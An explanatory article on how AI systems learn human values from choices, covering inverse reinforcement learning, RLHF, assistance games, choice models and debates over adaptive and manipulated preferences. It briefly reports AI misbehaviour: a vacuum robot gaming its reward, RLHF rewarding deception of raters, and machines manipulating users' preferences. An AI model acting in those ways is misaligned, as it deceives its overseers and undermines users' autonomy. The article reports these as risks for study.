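# Adaptive and irrational preferences in learning values from observed human choices

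## How machines learn what people want from their choices, and how choices mislead

Value learning means inferring what people value from evidence such as their choices, so that an AI system can act on it. It is part of AI alignment, the wider effort to make AI systems act in line with human wishes, interests or values. Engineers use value learning because objectives written by hand tend to go wrong. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for cleaning up dirt. The robot's best strategy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again, repeatedly. A robot that learned from its owner's behaviour might instead infer that she wants a clean floor.

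Choices are good evidence of what people want because people make them all day, computers record them, and a choice with something at stake can reveal more than an answer on a questionnaire. But people also choose based on false beliefs, against their own aims, or under the influence of someone who profits from the choice. Some have learned from hardship to want very little. Computer scientists and philosophers disagree about how a system should treat such choices.

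### Three ways of learning from behaviour

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, and the machine finds by trial and error the behaviour that earns the highest total. Inverse reinforcement learning reverses this. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined it as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The word "optimal" matters because behaviour is evidence of what someone wants only under some assumption about how wants lead to behaviour.

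Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on the pitfalls of the method, set out the version that uses Bayesian probability. The system starts with a prior probability for every candidate reward function R. For each R it computes how a person who wanted that would act in each situation. Then it compares those predictions with what the person did:

P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

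Here a₁ is the action she took in situation s₁, and so on. Observing her actions raises the probability of the reward functions that made those actions likely and lowers the probability of the others. Several usually remain plausible, because many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy.

Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that economists independently developed nearly the same mathematics as inverse reinforcement learning to predict how people would respond to a change in policy, such as a cut in car taxes. The largest published use of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Researchers used 110 million trips to estimate a function with 360 million adjustable numbers for how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and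 the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent. Route choice is about the easiest case for the method, because drivers mostly know what they want from a route and have not lowered their expectations after years of having only bad roads.

Chatbots learn from a different sort of choice, in which people compare pieces of the machine's own behaviour. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, as part of the dominant way of training AI assistants. In the version in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano and colleagues, 2017), three processes run at the same time. The system acts to earn as much predicted reward as it can, a person compares pairs of short clips of its behaviour and picks the better one in each, and a neural network adjusts its reward predictions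 to fit the picks so far. This last step usually uses the Bradley-Terry model, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents as canonical. The model assumes that each item has a hidden score, which people's comparisons reflect with some noise, and that the chance of a person picking one item over another depends only on the gap between their scores. *AssistanceZero* points out that the training can reward deception, because unhelpful behaviour can fool raters into approving it, and that it gives the system no incentive to stay unsure of a user's goal or to ask about it.

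Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a way to build in uncertainty about what people want. They saw two flaws in plain inverse reinforcement learning. First, a robot that adopted the desires it inferred from watching people in the morning would want coffee for itself. Second, a robot that only watches doesn't benefit from people's ability to teach, and making coffee efficiently is a poor way to show a newcomer where the spare coffee is. They proposed a two-player game instead, now usually called an assistance game. The human knows the reward function, the robot does not, and both receive the human's reward. The robot begins with a prior over possible reward functions and updates it based on what the human does. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) counts inaction, requests and permissions as evidence alongside choices. He stresses that a robot that is unsure what the human wants will generally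 defer to her and has no reason to stop her from switching it off.

For years researchers could solve assistance games only in toy settings with around ten possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant to help build houses in the video game Minecraft, where there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. With a simulated partner, the assistant cut the number of blocks the partner had to place or break from about 200 to 158 and raised the share of the house they finished from about 71 to 80 percent. Human players rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human assistant. But the goal in each game was a particular house that the player could see and the assistant could not, so the question of whether the player really wanted that house, or had good reason to, did not arise.

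The original definition also assumes, in general form, that the human observes her own reward function and that it stays fixed. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets the preference differ from round to round, though the human still knows it each time. Russell mentions variants for people who are imperfectly rational or do not know their own preferences. So the framework can do without the assumption, but it then needs a model of how people go wrong.

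### The Boltzmann model and the training course

That model of how people go wrong is part of a choice model: the assumed link between a person's preferences and beliefs and what she does, mistakes included. The commonest in AI research is the Boltzmann model, which takes its name from a distribution in physics. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain how it works:

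P(c) ∝ exp(β · U(c))

P(c) is the probability that the person chooses option c, U(c) is the utility she expects from it, and β is how reliably she picks the better options. At β = 0, she chooses at random, regardless of utility. As β grows, she takes the best option more often, and as β approaches infinity, the probability that she takes it approaches 1. In between, she is more likely to make mistakes that lose a little utility than mistakes that lose a lot. With two options and β = 1, the formula is the same as the Bradley-Terry model, and economists call it the logit model.

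Suppose now that a digital assistant handles a woman's messages, and that one message keeps coming back: the offer of a place on a training course. The course would be useful to Mira, since it would qualify her for better-paid work. She declines nine times in ten, and nothing in the record of her choices gives the reason. Dividing the formula for declining by the formula for accepting gives

P(decline) / P(accept) = exp(β · [U(decline) − U(accept)])

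The left side is 0.9 / 0.1, or 9, so the gap in utility is ln 9 divided by β. With β = 1, the model estimates that declining is better for Mira by ln 9, about 2.2 units. These units have meaning only relative to β. The same refusals give a gap of 1.1 at β = 2 and 4.4 at β = 0.5. The gap has the same sign for any positive β, however, and the model treats her one acceptance in ten as noise. An assistant that accepted this result without question might start turning the course down on her behalf.

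At least five stories fit her refusals:

- Mira believes that the course charges a fee. It is free.
- She means to enrol and keeps putting it off. On the tenth occasion she does what she meant to do all along.
- Someone who gains from her staying put, say an employer who would have to pay a qualified worker more, has worked on her until the idea repels her.
- Her life has offered so few openings that she has stopped hoping for any, and she thinks of courses as things for other people.
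- She knows exactly what the course offers and is content with the life she has.

If a choice model leaves out the real explanation for someone's behaviour, a system that uses it can badly misjudge what that person wants. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who travels to a café that has already closed. A system that assumes he knew it was closed concludes that he wanted something else, such as a walk. In their worked example of procrastination, a simulated person called Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last one. They ran inverse reinforcement learning on her behaviour with two choice models. The first treated her as rational apart from random noise, much as the Boltzmann model does. After six days of waiting, the inferred probability that she did not care about the task was close to 1. When she finally did the work, the estimate of how much she cared returned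 only to roughly where it had started, because the model attributed her behaviour over all nine days to noise. The second model allowed that Alice might be a hyperbolic discounter, someone who gives disproportionate weight to near-term costs and pleasures, and it never produced a confident estimate that she did not care.

Alice is invented, so her case can't be used to estimate how often real refusals are lapses. The simulation does show that more observations of the same kind can make a wrong conclusion look more certain. A hundred more refusals from Mira would not fix a model that doesn't account for procrastination.

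### Misleading choices and suspect preferences

If Mira is procrastinating, she wants the course, but her choices don't reflect that. Russell gives a chess example of the same problem, in which a machine that assumed perfect rationality might conclude from the loser's bad move that he preferred to lose. A more accurate choice model could, in principle, correct this error. It would not help if Mira has given up hoping for anything better, because then she does not want the course and her refusals reflect her preference correctly. Even a flawless inference would confirm that preference, so any doubt must be about the preference itself.

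A *misinformed preference* is a preference for an option that rests on a false belief about it. Mira has one because she wrongly believes the course charges a fee. Suppose that paying the fee would lower her utility by 5 units. She now rates the course 2.2 units below declining, but if she knew it was free, she would rate it 2.8 units above. Under the same model with β = 1, she would then accept about 94 percent of the time. Her underlying wants, to keep her savings and to earn more, don't need correcting, so one could almost as well class this case as a misleading choice.

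A *manipulated preference* is one produced by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgment. Honest persuasion does not count, even when it changes what she wants. The manipulator can also be the AI system. Russell warns that a machine might gradually mould a person's preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy, and he compares this with the way culture and propaganda already make people comply with those in power. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if alignment means only satisfying the preferences people express, the definition cannot distinguish a system that respects their agency from one that gets compliance by shaping what they want. Under that definition, an assistant that talked Mira out of her ambitions would count as equally aligned with one that found her a place.

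An *adaptive preference* is a preference shaped by a person's limited options. Some authors use the term only for harmful cases. Others use it whenever people adjust their wants to their circumstances, which sometimes seems healthy, as when an injured dancer comes to love teaching. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) worries about the harmful cases and quotes the economist Amartya Sen: a person with few opportunities and little hope "may be more easily reconciled to deprivations" than people who grew up in better circumstances.

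These kinds overlap. Mira's employer may have invented the fee. Learning the truth would then correct her false belief, but it might not remove the distaste he had cultivated. Outside influence alone does not discredit a preference. Russell observes that newborn infants lack the culturally informed preferences of adults, and suggests that people absorb many of their preferences from the behaviour of those around them. If social influence were enough to make a preference suspect, almost all preferences would be suspect.

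### What a system should follow

A system that discounts some preferences needs something else to align with. Gabriel, of the AI company DeepMind, distinguishes six possibilities, which can imply different answers even for the same woman and the same course.

| Target | What the system does | What Mira's assistant might do |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What she tells it to do, to the letter | Decline every offer for ever, because she once typed "decline these" |
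| Expressed intentions | What she means it to do | Decline this month's offers, if those were all she had in mind |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour shows that she prefers | Stop passing the offers on after enough refusals |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if she were informed and reasoned well about means | Disregard refusals that rested on the imaginary fee |
| Interests or well-being | What is best for her, objectively speaking | Favour the course if it would make her life go better |
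| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines that | Weigh her good against, for instance, her right to decide |

Inverse reinforcement learning in its plain form targets revealed preferences. Gabriel grants that the system can get the data it needs, that welfare economists have studied the approach thoroughly, and that it could help a machine respond sensibly in real time. But he notes that people rarely face emergencies, so their choices reveal little about what they would want in one. His main objections are moral. First, people have preferences for things that harm them, whether through ignorance, addiction, severe discounting of the future or a wish to hurt themselves. Second, they have preferences about other people's conduct, including their sexuality and private behaviour, and some of these preferences are plainly malicious. A system that counted them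 automatically could restrict the freedom or happiness of others. Third, preferences adapt to people's circumstances, so a system that responds to them may act on data that reflect entrenched discrimination.

Better choice models can address much of the worry about self-harm, because they can describe failings like ignorance and impatience, but they don't help with malice. Mira's employer may be entirely clear-headed in wanting her to stay unqualified, and a system that served him would learn that wish from his choices as accurately as it learned hers. Adaptation is no easier to handle when it is so deep that no hidden wish for the course remains. Gabriel concludes that AI cannot become ethical just by learning from people's existing choices, since people could be mistaken. This is plainly right about mistakes of fact. Whether a well-informed, clear-headed preference about one's own life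 can also be mistaken is a much harder question, and much of the disagreement over adaptive preferences is about how to answer it.

Most technical work on alignment does not explain what it means by values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers from 2016 to 2024 and found that 79 percent neither defined nor described values, while 82 percent used preferences as a stand-in. The first figure is more striking because the review had already excluded papers that mentioned value alignment only in passing. It is also less reliable than the second. Pairs of annotators agreed only about 75 percent of the time on whether a paper defined value, and a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, on which 1 is perfect, was 0.22. They agreed about 85 percent of the time on whether a paper treated values as preferences or as principles. The sample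 was built from four highly cited papers, mostly on training with human feedback, which uses comparisons between outputs, so preferences are probably more prominent in it than in alignment research as a whole. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a separate review of 172 papers, found similar problems with definitions of "value alignment", which were diverse, often shallow, and sometimes missing.

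Among those who do take a position on what a system should do about a preference like Mira's, there are five main views:

- The system should take people's preferences as they are, and if Mira really does not want the course, that settles the matter.
- It should correct for false beliefs and mistakes, and follow what she would choose without them.
- It should aim at what she would endorse after careful reflection.
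- It should look at how her preference came about, and trust it less if deprivation or manipulation produced it.
- It should judge her preference against a standard outside it, such as her well-being, people's rights or the social role that the system fills.

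## The view that people's preferences should be taken as they are

On this view, a machine may conclude that Mira misread a message or kept putting off a decision, but it may not conclude that she wants the wrong things. The best-known version for AI comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, proposed three principles for designing AI systems, which his essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* restates:

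- The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible.
- At the start, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
- Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

Russell writes "preferences" rather than "values" to keep moral judgement out of the term. When the editor of *Noema* magazine objected that humanity has no single set of values for AI to follow, Russell replied that nobody he knew of in alignment research meant to install one. Gardels, in *Human-Compatible AI*, prints that reply with a passage from Russell's book. In the passage, Russell explains that in everyday speech, values are what people use to resolve moral dilemmas. In economics and AI, "value" means something close to utility and covers how much someone wants anything, including a pizza. Russell intends the technical sense. He wants designers to avoid putting values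 into a machine, because they would probably get them wrong and the result could be catastrophic. He thinks the machine should instead learn to predict which life each person would prefer, and should treat its predictions as uncertain.

This is a strong argument against letting engineers correct people's preferences. Anyone who corrects Mira's preferences needs a standard for doing so, and a widely used assistant would apply that standard to millions of people who never agreed to it. Russell accepts limits where one person's preferences threaten another, and would have machines ignore sadistic preferences, but Mira's refusals threaten nobody.

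### Preferences over whole lives

Someone can take people's preferences as they are and still recognize that choices don't always reflect them. Russell's chess player blunders without wanting to lose, and Lee Sedol, the Go champion whom the program AlphaGo beat, did the same. Russell notes that Lee played at least one move that guaranteed his defeat, because he could not calculate far enough ahead. Life is much harder to calculate than Go, since by Russell's estimate a lifetime contains about twenty trillion choices of how to move one's muscles. People cope by working within nested tasks and ignoring nearly everything outside the current one. If Mira sees the offer while clearing her messages before work, it may not occur to her that she could enroll just then.

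Russell defines preferences over complete future lives. He imagines a person watching two films, each showing one way her life could go, and then saying which life she prefers. Nobody can run this experiment, but he thinks that in many cases she would have a clear answer. A choice between two job titles is much weaker evidence of her preferences. A school-leaver choosing between "librarian" and "coal miner" may not know how much she would mind coal dust, what she could achieve in either career, or whether the local mine will stay open.

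Mira can also be wrong about her own tastes. Russell gives the example of Harriet, who avoids durian, a pungent fruit, until someone slips a little into her fruit salad and she finds it sublime. He says a tactful robot could help by pointing out where her preferences rest on prejudice or fear of the unknown. So the assistant can tell Mira that she might enjoy the course. But if she would choose the life without the qualification after watching both films, the assistant has no further grounds for objecting.

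A critic might propose pleasure as a neutral check on Harriet's answer. Russell discusses an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman in which people held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds, and on another occasion did the same followed by 30 more seconds at 15°C. Most preferred to repeat the longer session, although it contained all the discomfort of the shorter one and more. Kahneman called this a mistake, but he also wrote that no theory of well-being can ignore what people want, and Russell agrees with this second point. Suppose Harriet can have five moments of pleasure worth 10 each, or five worth 0, 0, 40, 0 and 0. The first series adds up to 50 and the second to 40, but it is not irrational for her to prefer the second.

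### When the preferences themselves change

Russell concedes that people's preferences can be altered, and that this poses a serious philosophical challenge to his programme. He separates preference update, in which someone learns more about what she already prefers, from preference change, in which the preference itself becomes different. Tasting durian produces an update, while drugs and brain surgery are extreme causes of preference change.

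When a person's preferences change, it is unclear which ones a machine should follow. Patients often revise their views about end-of-life care, sometimes dramatically, once they are seriously ill, and doctors must then decide which view to respect. Russell asks whether a machine should help the person of 2022, the same person in 2035, or some average of the two, and he leaves the question open. It matters for Mira because the course could change her. She may be glad afterwards that she went, even though she would now rather not become someone who feels that way. The rule in Russell's book that machines should follow the current preferences of current people favours what Mira wants now, and it lets the machine adjust when she changes her mind.

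Russell compares machines that mould people's preferences to propaganda, but this comparison raises a problem for his own view. If propaganda has already shaped people's wants to suit those in power, a machine that serves those wants as they are furthers the aims of the propaganda. Russell's remedies mostly concern future changes in preferences. He says machines cannot avoid changing preferences, because any useful household robot will alter its owner's wants just by being there. However, they could learn people's *meta-preferences*, meaning their preferences about which processes of change are acceptable. For example, someone might welcome new wants that came from travel, debate or a period of solitude, but reject those that came from a blow to the head.

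Russell is uneasy about nudges, small changes in how options are presented that steer people towards supposedly better choices, because each nudge assumes a particular idea of a better life. He would prefer aids that show people the long-term consequences of their decisions. One could show Mira what qualified workers earn after five years. Its neutrality would depend on what else it showed her, such as the evenings she would lose.

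In the 80,000 Hours interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, Russell argues that the first principle already protects autonomy, since people do not want to become feeble and dependent, so a well-designed machine would sometimes refuse to tie a person's shoelaces. He also considers whether designers could make conscious machines that are happiest when they serve. He objects that nobody would accept drugging a human being into contentment with permanent servitude. The drugged servant gets everything he now wants, so the objection must appeal to what he wanted before the drugs or to the freedom he has lost. His earlier preferences are enough to condemn the drugging, but the same argument does not help someone whose hopes have been low since childhood, because she has no earlier preference to restore.

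### Adaptation as an ordinary fact about preferences

Some philosophers deny that adaptive preferences need special treatment. In his 2017 article *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, Dale Dorsey argues that a preference does not lose authority merely because it is adaptive.

The argument for taking people's preferences as they are starts with cases where adaptation is harmless. An injured dancer may come to love teaching, and nobody thinks less of her new preference because of how it arose, so adaptation alone cannot discredit a preference. Troubling cases involve something else as well. A wife may put up with violence because she believes that all husbands are violent, or because she is afraid to leave, and her life may be going badly by almost any measure. But the false belief, the fear or the misery would be a reason for concern even if she had never adapted to anything, so calling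 her preference adaptive does not help explain the concern.

One can accept all of this and still find the category useful, because adaptation might be a sign of false beliefs, fear or misery that a machine should look for. But everyone has adapted to something, so a machine that checked for adaptation in general would find it constantly. Checking only for adaptation to unjust limits would flag fewer cases, but the machine would first have to judge which limits are unjust, which requires the kind of moral standard that Russell wanted to keep out.

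Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) argues that many preferences philosophers dismiss as sour grapes, after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour, are fully rational and worth pursuing. It is often sensible to want what one can get. A person who keeps longing for a career that is closed to her spends effort and hope on it that she could put into a life she might actually have. Bruckner does not defend every adaptive preference. He separates the good from the bad by the person's own appraisal of the preference, regardless of what caused it. This test goes some way beyond taking preferences as they are, towards asking what people endorse.

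His defence also fits Mira less well than it seems to. Adapting to what is feasible makes sense while the limits last, but her course is open to her and free. If she stopped wanting such courses because none were available, that reason no longer applies. Still, she may since have built a life around other people and other work. Those attachments are real even if she formed them because she had no choice, and they can give her a good reason to decline now.

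### Disabled people's reports about their own lives

Many disabled people say that their disability does not make their lives worse. Outsiders who feel sure they are wrong attribute these reports to adaptation. Elizabeth Barnes, in her 2009 article *Disability and Adaptive Preference* and her 2016 book *The Minority Body*, argues that this assumes the point in dispute, because contentment with a disability only needs explaining away if someone has already decided that disability is bad. The outsiders' reasoning would also allow a hostile society to dismiss gay people who say they are glad to be gay.

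Surveys support her, because outsiders are poor judges of these lives. For *Quality of Life Following Spinal Cord Injury* (1994), Gerhart and colleagues asked 233 emergency-care workers to imagine having a severe spinal cord injury. Only 18 percent thought they would be glad to be alive, compared with 92 percent of a group who had such injuries. Only 17 percent of the workers expected their quality of life to be average or better, while 86 percent of the injured group said theirs was. Albrecht and Devlieger interviewed 153 disabled people for *The Disability Paradox* (1999). Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3 percent called their quality of life good or excellent. Almost half did not, so the interviews don't support the idea that disabled people say they are content whatever their circumstances.

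A sceptic can answer that people with lowered expectations may simply mean less by "good". Riis and colleagues came close to testing this in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (2005). They gave handheld computers to 49 kidney dialysis patients and 49 healthy people, and asked them to report their mood at random moments over about a week. Such reports depend less on a person's standards for a whole life than an overall rating does. The study found no evidence that the patients were less happy, though healthy people predicted that they would be. But with only 49 people in each group, it could easily have missed a modest difference.

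The best evidence on the other side is Richard Lucas's 2007 paper, *Long-Term Disability Is Associated With Lasting Changes in Subjective Well-Being*. Lucas used yearly national surveys to track 679 people in Germany and 272 in Britain from before they became disabled until several years afterwards. Their well-being fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations, a moderate to large drop, and recovered little. This counts against any claim that people adapt completely. It doesn't show that their reports are worthless, because Lucas's data are also disabled people's own reports. If adaptation made everyone say that life was fine, he would have found no drop. The figures also don't separate the effects of an impairment from those of lost income or bad treatment by others.

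A machine should therefore be slow to assume that someone's contentment is a sign that something is wrong. It is less clear how far this lesson applies to Mira. Someone who became disabled as an adult has lived both with and without a disability, while the emergency workers had only lived without one. Mira knows her present life far better than any assistant does, but she has never lived the life that the course might lead to.

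### Whether there is an error-free chooser inside

Russell's version still depends on separating what people prefer from the mistakes they make in acting on it. The economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden attack that separation in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016). They use "preference purification" to mean a common method in behavioural economics, in which economists treat inconsistencies in a person's observed choices as errors and reconstruct the preferences she would have acted on had she reasoned correctly. They argue that economists who use this method picture a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology gives no good reason to believe in such an agent.

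Suppose a cafeteria customer takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. He knows how both taste and how they affect his health. An economist wants to know which he would choose if he made no errors. But his attraction to whatever is in front of him involves no false belief or mistake in logic, and better reasoning might not remove it. He may have no context-free preference between cake and fruit for the economist to recover.

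The objection applies to Russell as well as to economists. It barely affects the Lee Sedol example, because the rules of Go define winning and Lee had plainly come to win. Mira's procrastination is a harder case, because she meant to enrol a week before the offer arrived but would rather not on the day. To call her refusal an error, the machine has to treat her earlier preference as her real one. Even showing her the two films may not settle which preference is real. Kahneman's cold-water subjects seem to have judged an experience largely by how it ended, so her verdict could depend on where each film stopped.

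Defenders of purification can reply that some mistakes are obvious without any theory of an inner self. If Mira declines because she thinks the course charges a fee, she will say she was mistaken as soon as she learns that it is free. That seems right, and it suggests that a machine should treat something as an error only if the person would readily recognise it as one.

Sugden's own alternative avoids the need to find a true preference at all. In *The Opportunity Criterion*, an article of 2004, and in his 2018 book *The Community of Advantage*, he proposes judging arrangements by the opportunities that they give people. Let O be the set of options open to someone and O′ another set. If O′ contains everything in O, then O′ is at least as good for her, and she is free to choose from it differently on different days without anyone having to say which choice was the real one:

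O ⊆ O′ implies that O′ is at least as good as O

While the offer is open, Mira can enrol or decline. If the assistant starts declining for her, she can effectively only decline, so by this measure it has made her worse off, whether or not she would ever have enrolled. Russell's framework sometimes leads to similar behaviour for a different reason. His essay reports that a robot that knows nothing about a person's preferences will still act to widen that person's choices.

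The criterion has two weaknesses. First, it cannot rank two sets of options when each contains something the other lacks, so it gives no way to choose between a course and a cash grant for Mira. Second, people sometimes want fewer options. In the legend that Russell retells, Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Sugden can allow people to bind themselves if they choose to, but someone must then decide whether the sailors should obey Ulysses when he begs for release.

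### Lowered hopes and what the assistant should do

The most serious objection to taking preferences as they are is that it can entrench deprivation. Amartya Sen worried about people who have become reconciled to having little, and his worry also applies to a machine that learns from their choices. If Mira's assistant sees her decline training courses and stops showing them to her, she comes across fewer openings and has even less reason to hope for one. A training agency that learns from thousands of people like her may close the courses in their district for lack of demand.

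Defenders of this view can reasonably object to the shortage of openings without calling Mira's preference defective. Respecting what she wants doesn't require anyone to reduce her options, and by Sugden's criterion the shortage was a wrong to her whatever she came to feel about it.

The reply is weaker when people compete for something scarce. Suppose one place is left. Mira, who has begun to take an interest, would gain 1 unit of utility from it, while another applicant, who has always expected such chances, would gain 3. A machine that maximises the sum of everyone's utility, the simple case Russell gave Gardels to show how AI could respect plural values, would give the place to the other applicant because Mira has learned to want less. A designer could use a lottery instead, and could reasonably doubt whether the two women's utilities can be compared. But choosing a lottery because it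 is fair relies on a standard that doesn't come from either woman's preferences.

The view gives fairly definite advice for the assistant that handles Mira's messages when nobody else is competing for the course place. The assistant should tell her that the course is free and ask whether she wants to keep seeing the offer. If she says she keeps meaning to enrol, it can offer a reminder or help with the form. It should not enrol her, hide the decline button or keep pressing her. If her employer has influenced her, the assistant should look for signs that she objects to that kind of influence, since that objection is one of her preferences too. If she knows what the course offers and still declines, the assistant should accept her answer, even if she declines because she gave up hoping years ago.

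## The view that false beliefs and mistakes should be corrected

When Mira declines the course because she thinks it charges a fee, an assistant that takes her preferences as they are can tell her that it is free. A more ambitious assistant would correct for her mistake when estimating what she wants, and would aim to satisfy her informed preference even if it conflicted with her choices. People who hold this view don't try to correct a person's ends. David Hume similarly thought that reason could fault a desire only for resting on a false belief or a bad choice of means. The view is attractive because facts, such as the price of the course, can settle many of the corrections.

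### The fee and the lowered hopes

With β at 1, the Boltzmann model put the course 2.2 units below declining. Suppose that the fee Mira believes in would cost her 3 units, rather than the 5 in the earlier example. The system adds it back as before:

−2.2 + 3 = +0.8

The free course is worth 0.8 units more to her than declining, and if she knew it was free she would accept about 69 percent of the time. But she may be unsure whether there is a fee. If she thinks there is one with probability q, that belief lowers her estimate of the course's value by only 3q units. Correcting the belief then makes the course worth taking only if q is above about 0.73, so a vague worry about a fee would not be enough to explain her refusals.

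If Mira has stopped hoping for anything better, there may be no false belief to remove. The estimate then stays at −2.2, and the assistant should let her decline.

Lowered hopes often include beliefs, though, and some of those are false. Suppose the work of the course is worth −3.4 units to Mira and passing is worth 6. If she thinks her chance of passing is 20 percent, the course is worth 0.2 × 6 − 3.4, or −2.2. If her real chance is 70 percent, the corrected value is 0.7 × 6 − 3.4, or +0.8. But she might judge her chance correctly and have learned to value a qualification at only 1.7 units. The course is then worth about −2.2 again, and she has no false belief to correct.

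| Why Mira declines | What the system corrects | Value of the course after correction |
|---|---|---|
| She believes in a fee worth 3 units | Her belief about the price | +0.8 |
| She underrates her chance of passing | Her belief about her chances | +0.8 |
| She has learned to want little | Nothing | −2.2 |
| She is content with the life she has | Nothing | −2.2 |

Correcting false beliefs can help with more cases of adaptive preference than it first seems to, since a person who thinks courses are for other people may be wrong about who passes them. It can't help when a discouraging belief is true. If the examiners in her town fail most people from her background, her estimate of 20 percent may be accurate, and the system has no error to correct even though she has good reason to complain.

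### Inferring beliefs and impatience along with wants

The assistant can't see what Mira believes, so it has to infer that too. The usual method extends the Bayesian calculation from reward functions to combinations of wants and beliefs. In a simple form, with U for what she wants and b for what she believes:

P(U, b | actions) ∝ P(U) × P(b) × P(a₁ | U, b) × P(a₂ | U, b) × …

*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives a fuller version, in which a person's beliefs change as the world around her changes. It then simplifies the calculation by assuming that she knows her surroundings perfectly. That may be reasonable for the tasks it studies, but it would prevent the system from concluding that she refused because she mistakenly believed there was a fee, whatever it observed.

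Mira might believe there is a fee and value a free course at +0.8, or she might know the course is free and value it at −2.2. Both possibilities predict nine refusals in ten, so her refusals don't change the odds between them. If the system initially assigned the second possibility four times the probability of the first, that ratio will be the same after a thousand refusals. A general proof shows that choices alone do not determine the model of a person's errors. Telling Mira the course is free would help distinguish the two possibilities, because she would then accept 69 percent of the time if she had been misinformed and 10 percent if she had already known. A single acceptance would multiply the odds of her having been misinformed by about seven, while a refusal would cut them to about a third of their previous value.

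An early demonstration of joint inference came from Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, who added impatience to the mix. They described a person by her utilities, her beliefs, how noisily she chooses, and whether and how steeply she discounts the future. For the discounting they used a hyperbolic curve, which shrinks the value of an outcome d days away to

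U / (1 + k·d)

where a larger k means more impatience. With k = 1, $100 today beats $110 tomorrow, because 110 / 2 is only 55. Thirty days ahead, the same person prefers to wait the extra day, since 110 / 32 is more than 100 / 31. When the thirtieth day arrives, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

Under the same formula, Mira puts off enrolling. Suppose filling in the form takes 2 units of effort that day and brings a benefit of 6 units four weeks later, with d measured in weeks. Ten weeks beforehand, enrolling looks worth −2/11 + 6/15, or about +0.2, so she plans to do it. On the day it looks worth −2 + 6/5, or −0.8, and she declines. Evans and colleagues distinguished naive people, who don't foresee this reversal, from sophisticated ones, who do and plan around it. If Mira is naive, she keeps intending to enrol next time, but if she is sophisticated, she might ask a friend to sit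 with her until she has sent the form.

In one test, a simulated person looking for lunch in a small grid of streets headed for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passed a doughnut shop on the way and went in. The system inferred that she was either choosing very noisily or naive. If she was naive, she must have preferred the café enough to set out for it, but not enough to resist the doughnuts when she passed the shop. In another test, a person chose doughnuts two times out of three, and the system still assigned a probability of 0.59 to her preferring the café. Without hyperbolic discounting in the model, it inferred that she preferred doughnuts.

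Evans and colleagues then asked people to judge the same walkers. When 120 participants knew that a walker liked the café and had accurate beliefs, they rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation of the route. Another 71 people, who knew neither fact, wrote their own explanations, which often mentioned false beliefs, such as not knowing that a nearer shop was open. The evidence is weaker for the walker who mostly chose doughnuts. Of 50 participants, 54 percent thought she preferred the café, which is hard to distinguish from an even split. The reported margin of error was 7 points, but if each person gave one answer, the usual 95 percent margin would be nearer 14. Agreement with human judges also shows only that the system explains behaviour as people do. Evans and colleagues listed finding a better standard of comparison as a priority.

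Evans and colleagues' treatment of impatience is also more open to dispute than their treatment of false beliefs. They counted a walker's undiscounted utilities as her preferences, so by their method enrolling is worth 6 − 2, or +4, to Mira. Critics of preference purification would say that this simply favors her earlier plan over what she wants on the day. The case for correction is stronger when the person herself takes a side. Evans and colleagues mention a daily smoker who wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette, and his regret is evidence independent of the designer's idea of good health.

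### When nobody knows the mistake in advance

Evans and colleagues had to specify which kinds of mistake their system should look for. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) described a system that infers one broad kind from behavior: mistaken beliefs about the effects of one's actions. They assumed that a person acts sensibly given what she expects each action to do. From her actions on tasks with known goals, the system infers the expectations under which those actions would make the most sense. It then uses those expectations to interpret her actions when her goal is unknown.

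Several imagined worlds usually fit the same behaviour. With only one known task, for instance, a person's behaviour could fit the belief that every action takes her straight to the goal. Reddy and colleagues reduced the problem by using several tasks, and by assuming in some tests that the imagined world resembled the real one. In a simulated maze, their method recovered the goals of misguided walkers, while ordinary inverse reinforcement learning did not. A rival method for learning goals and beliefs at the same time did better than chance but much worse than theirs.

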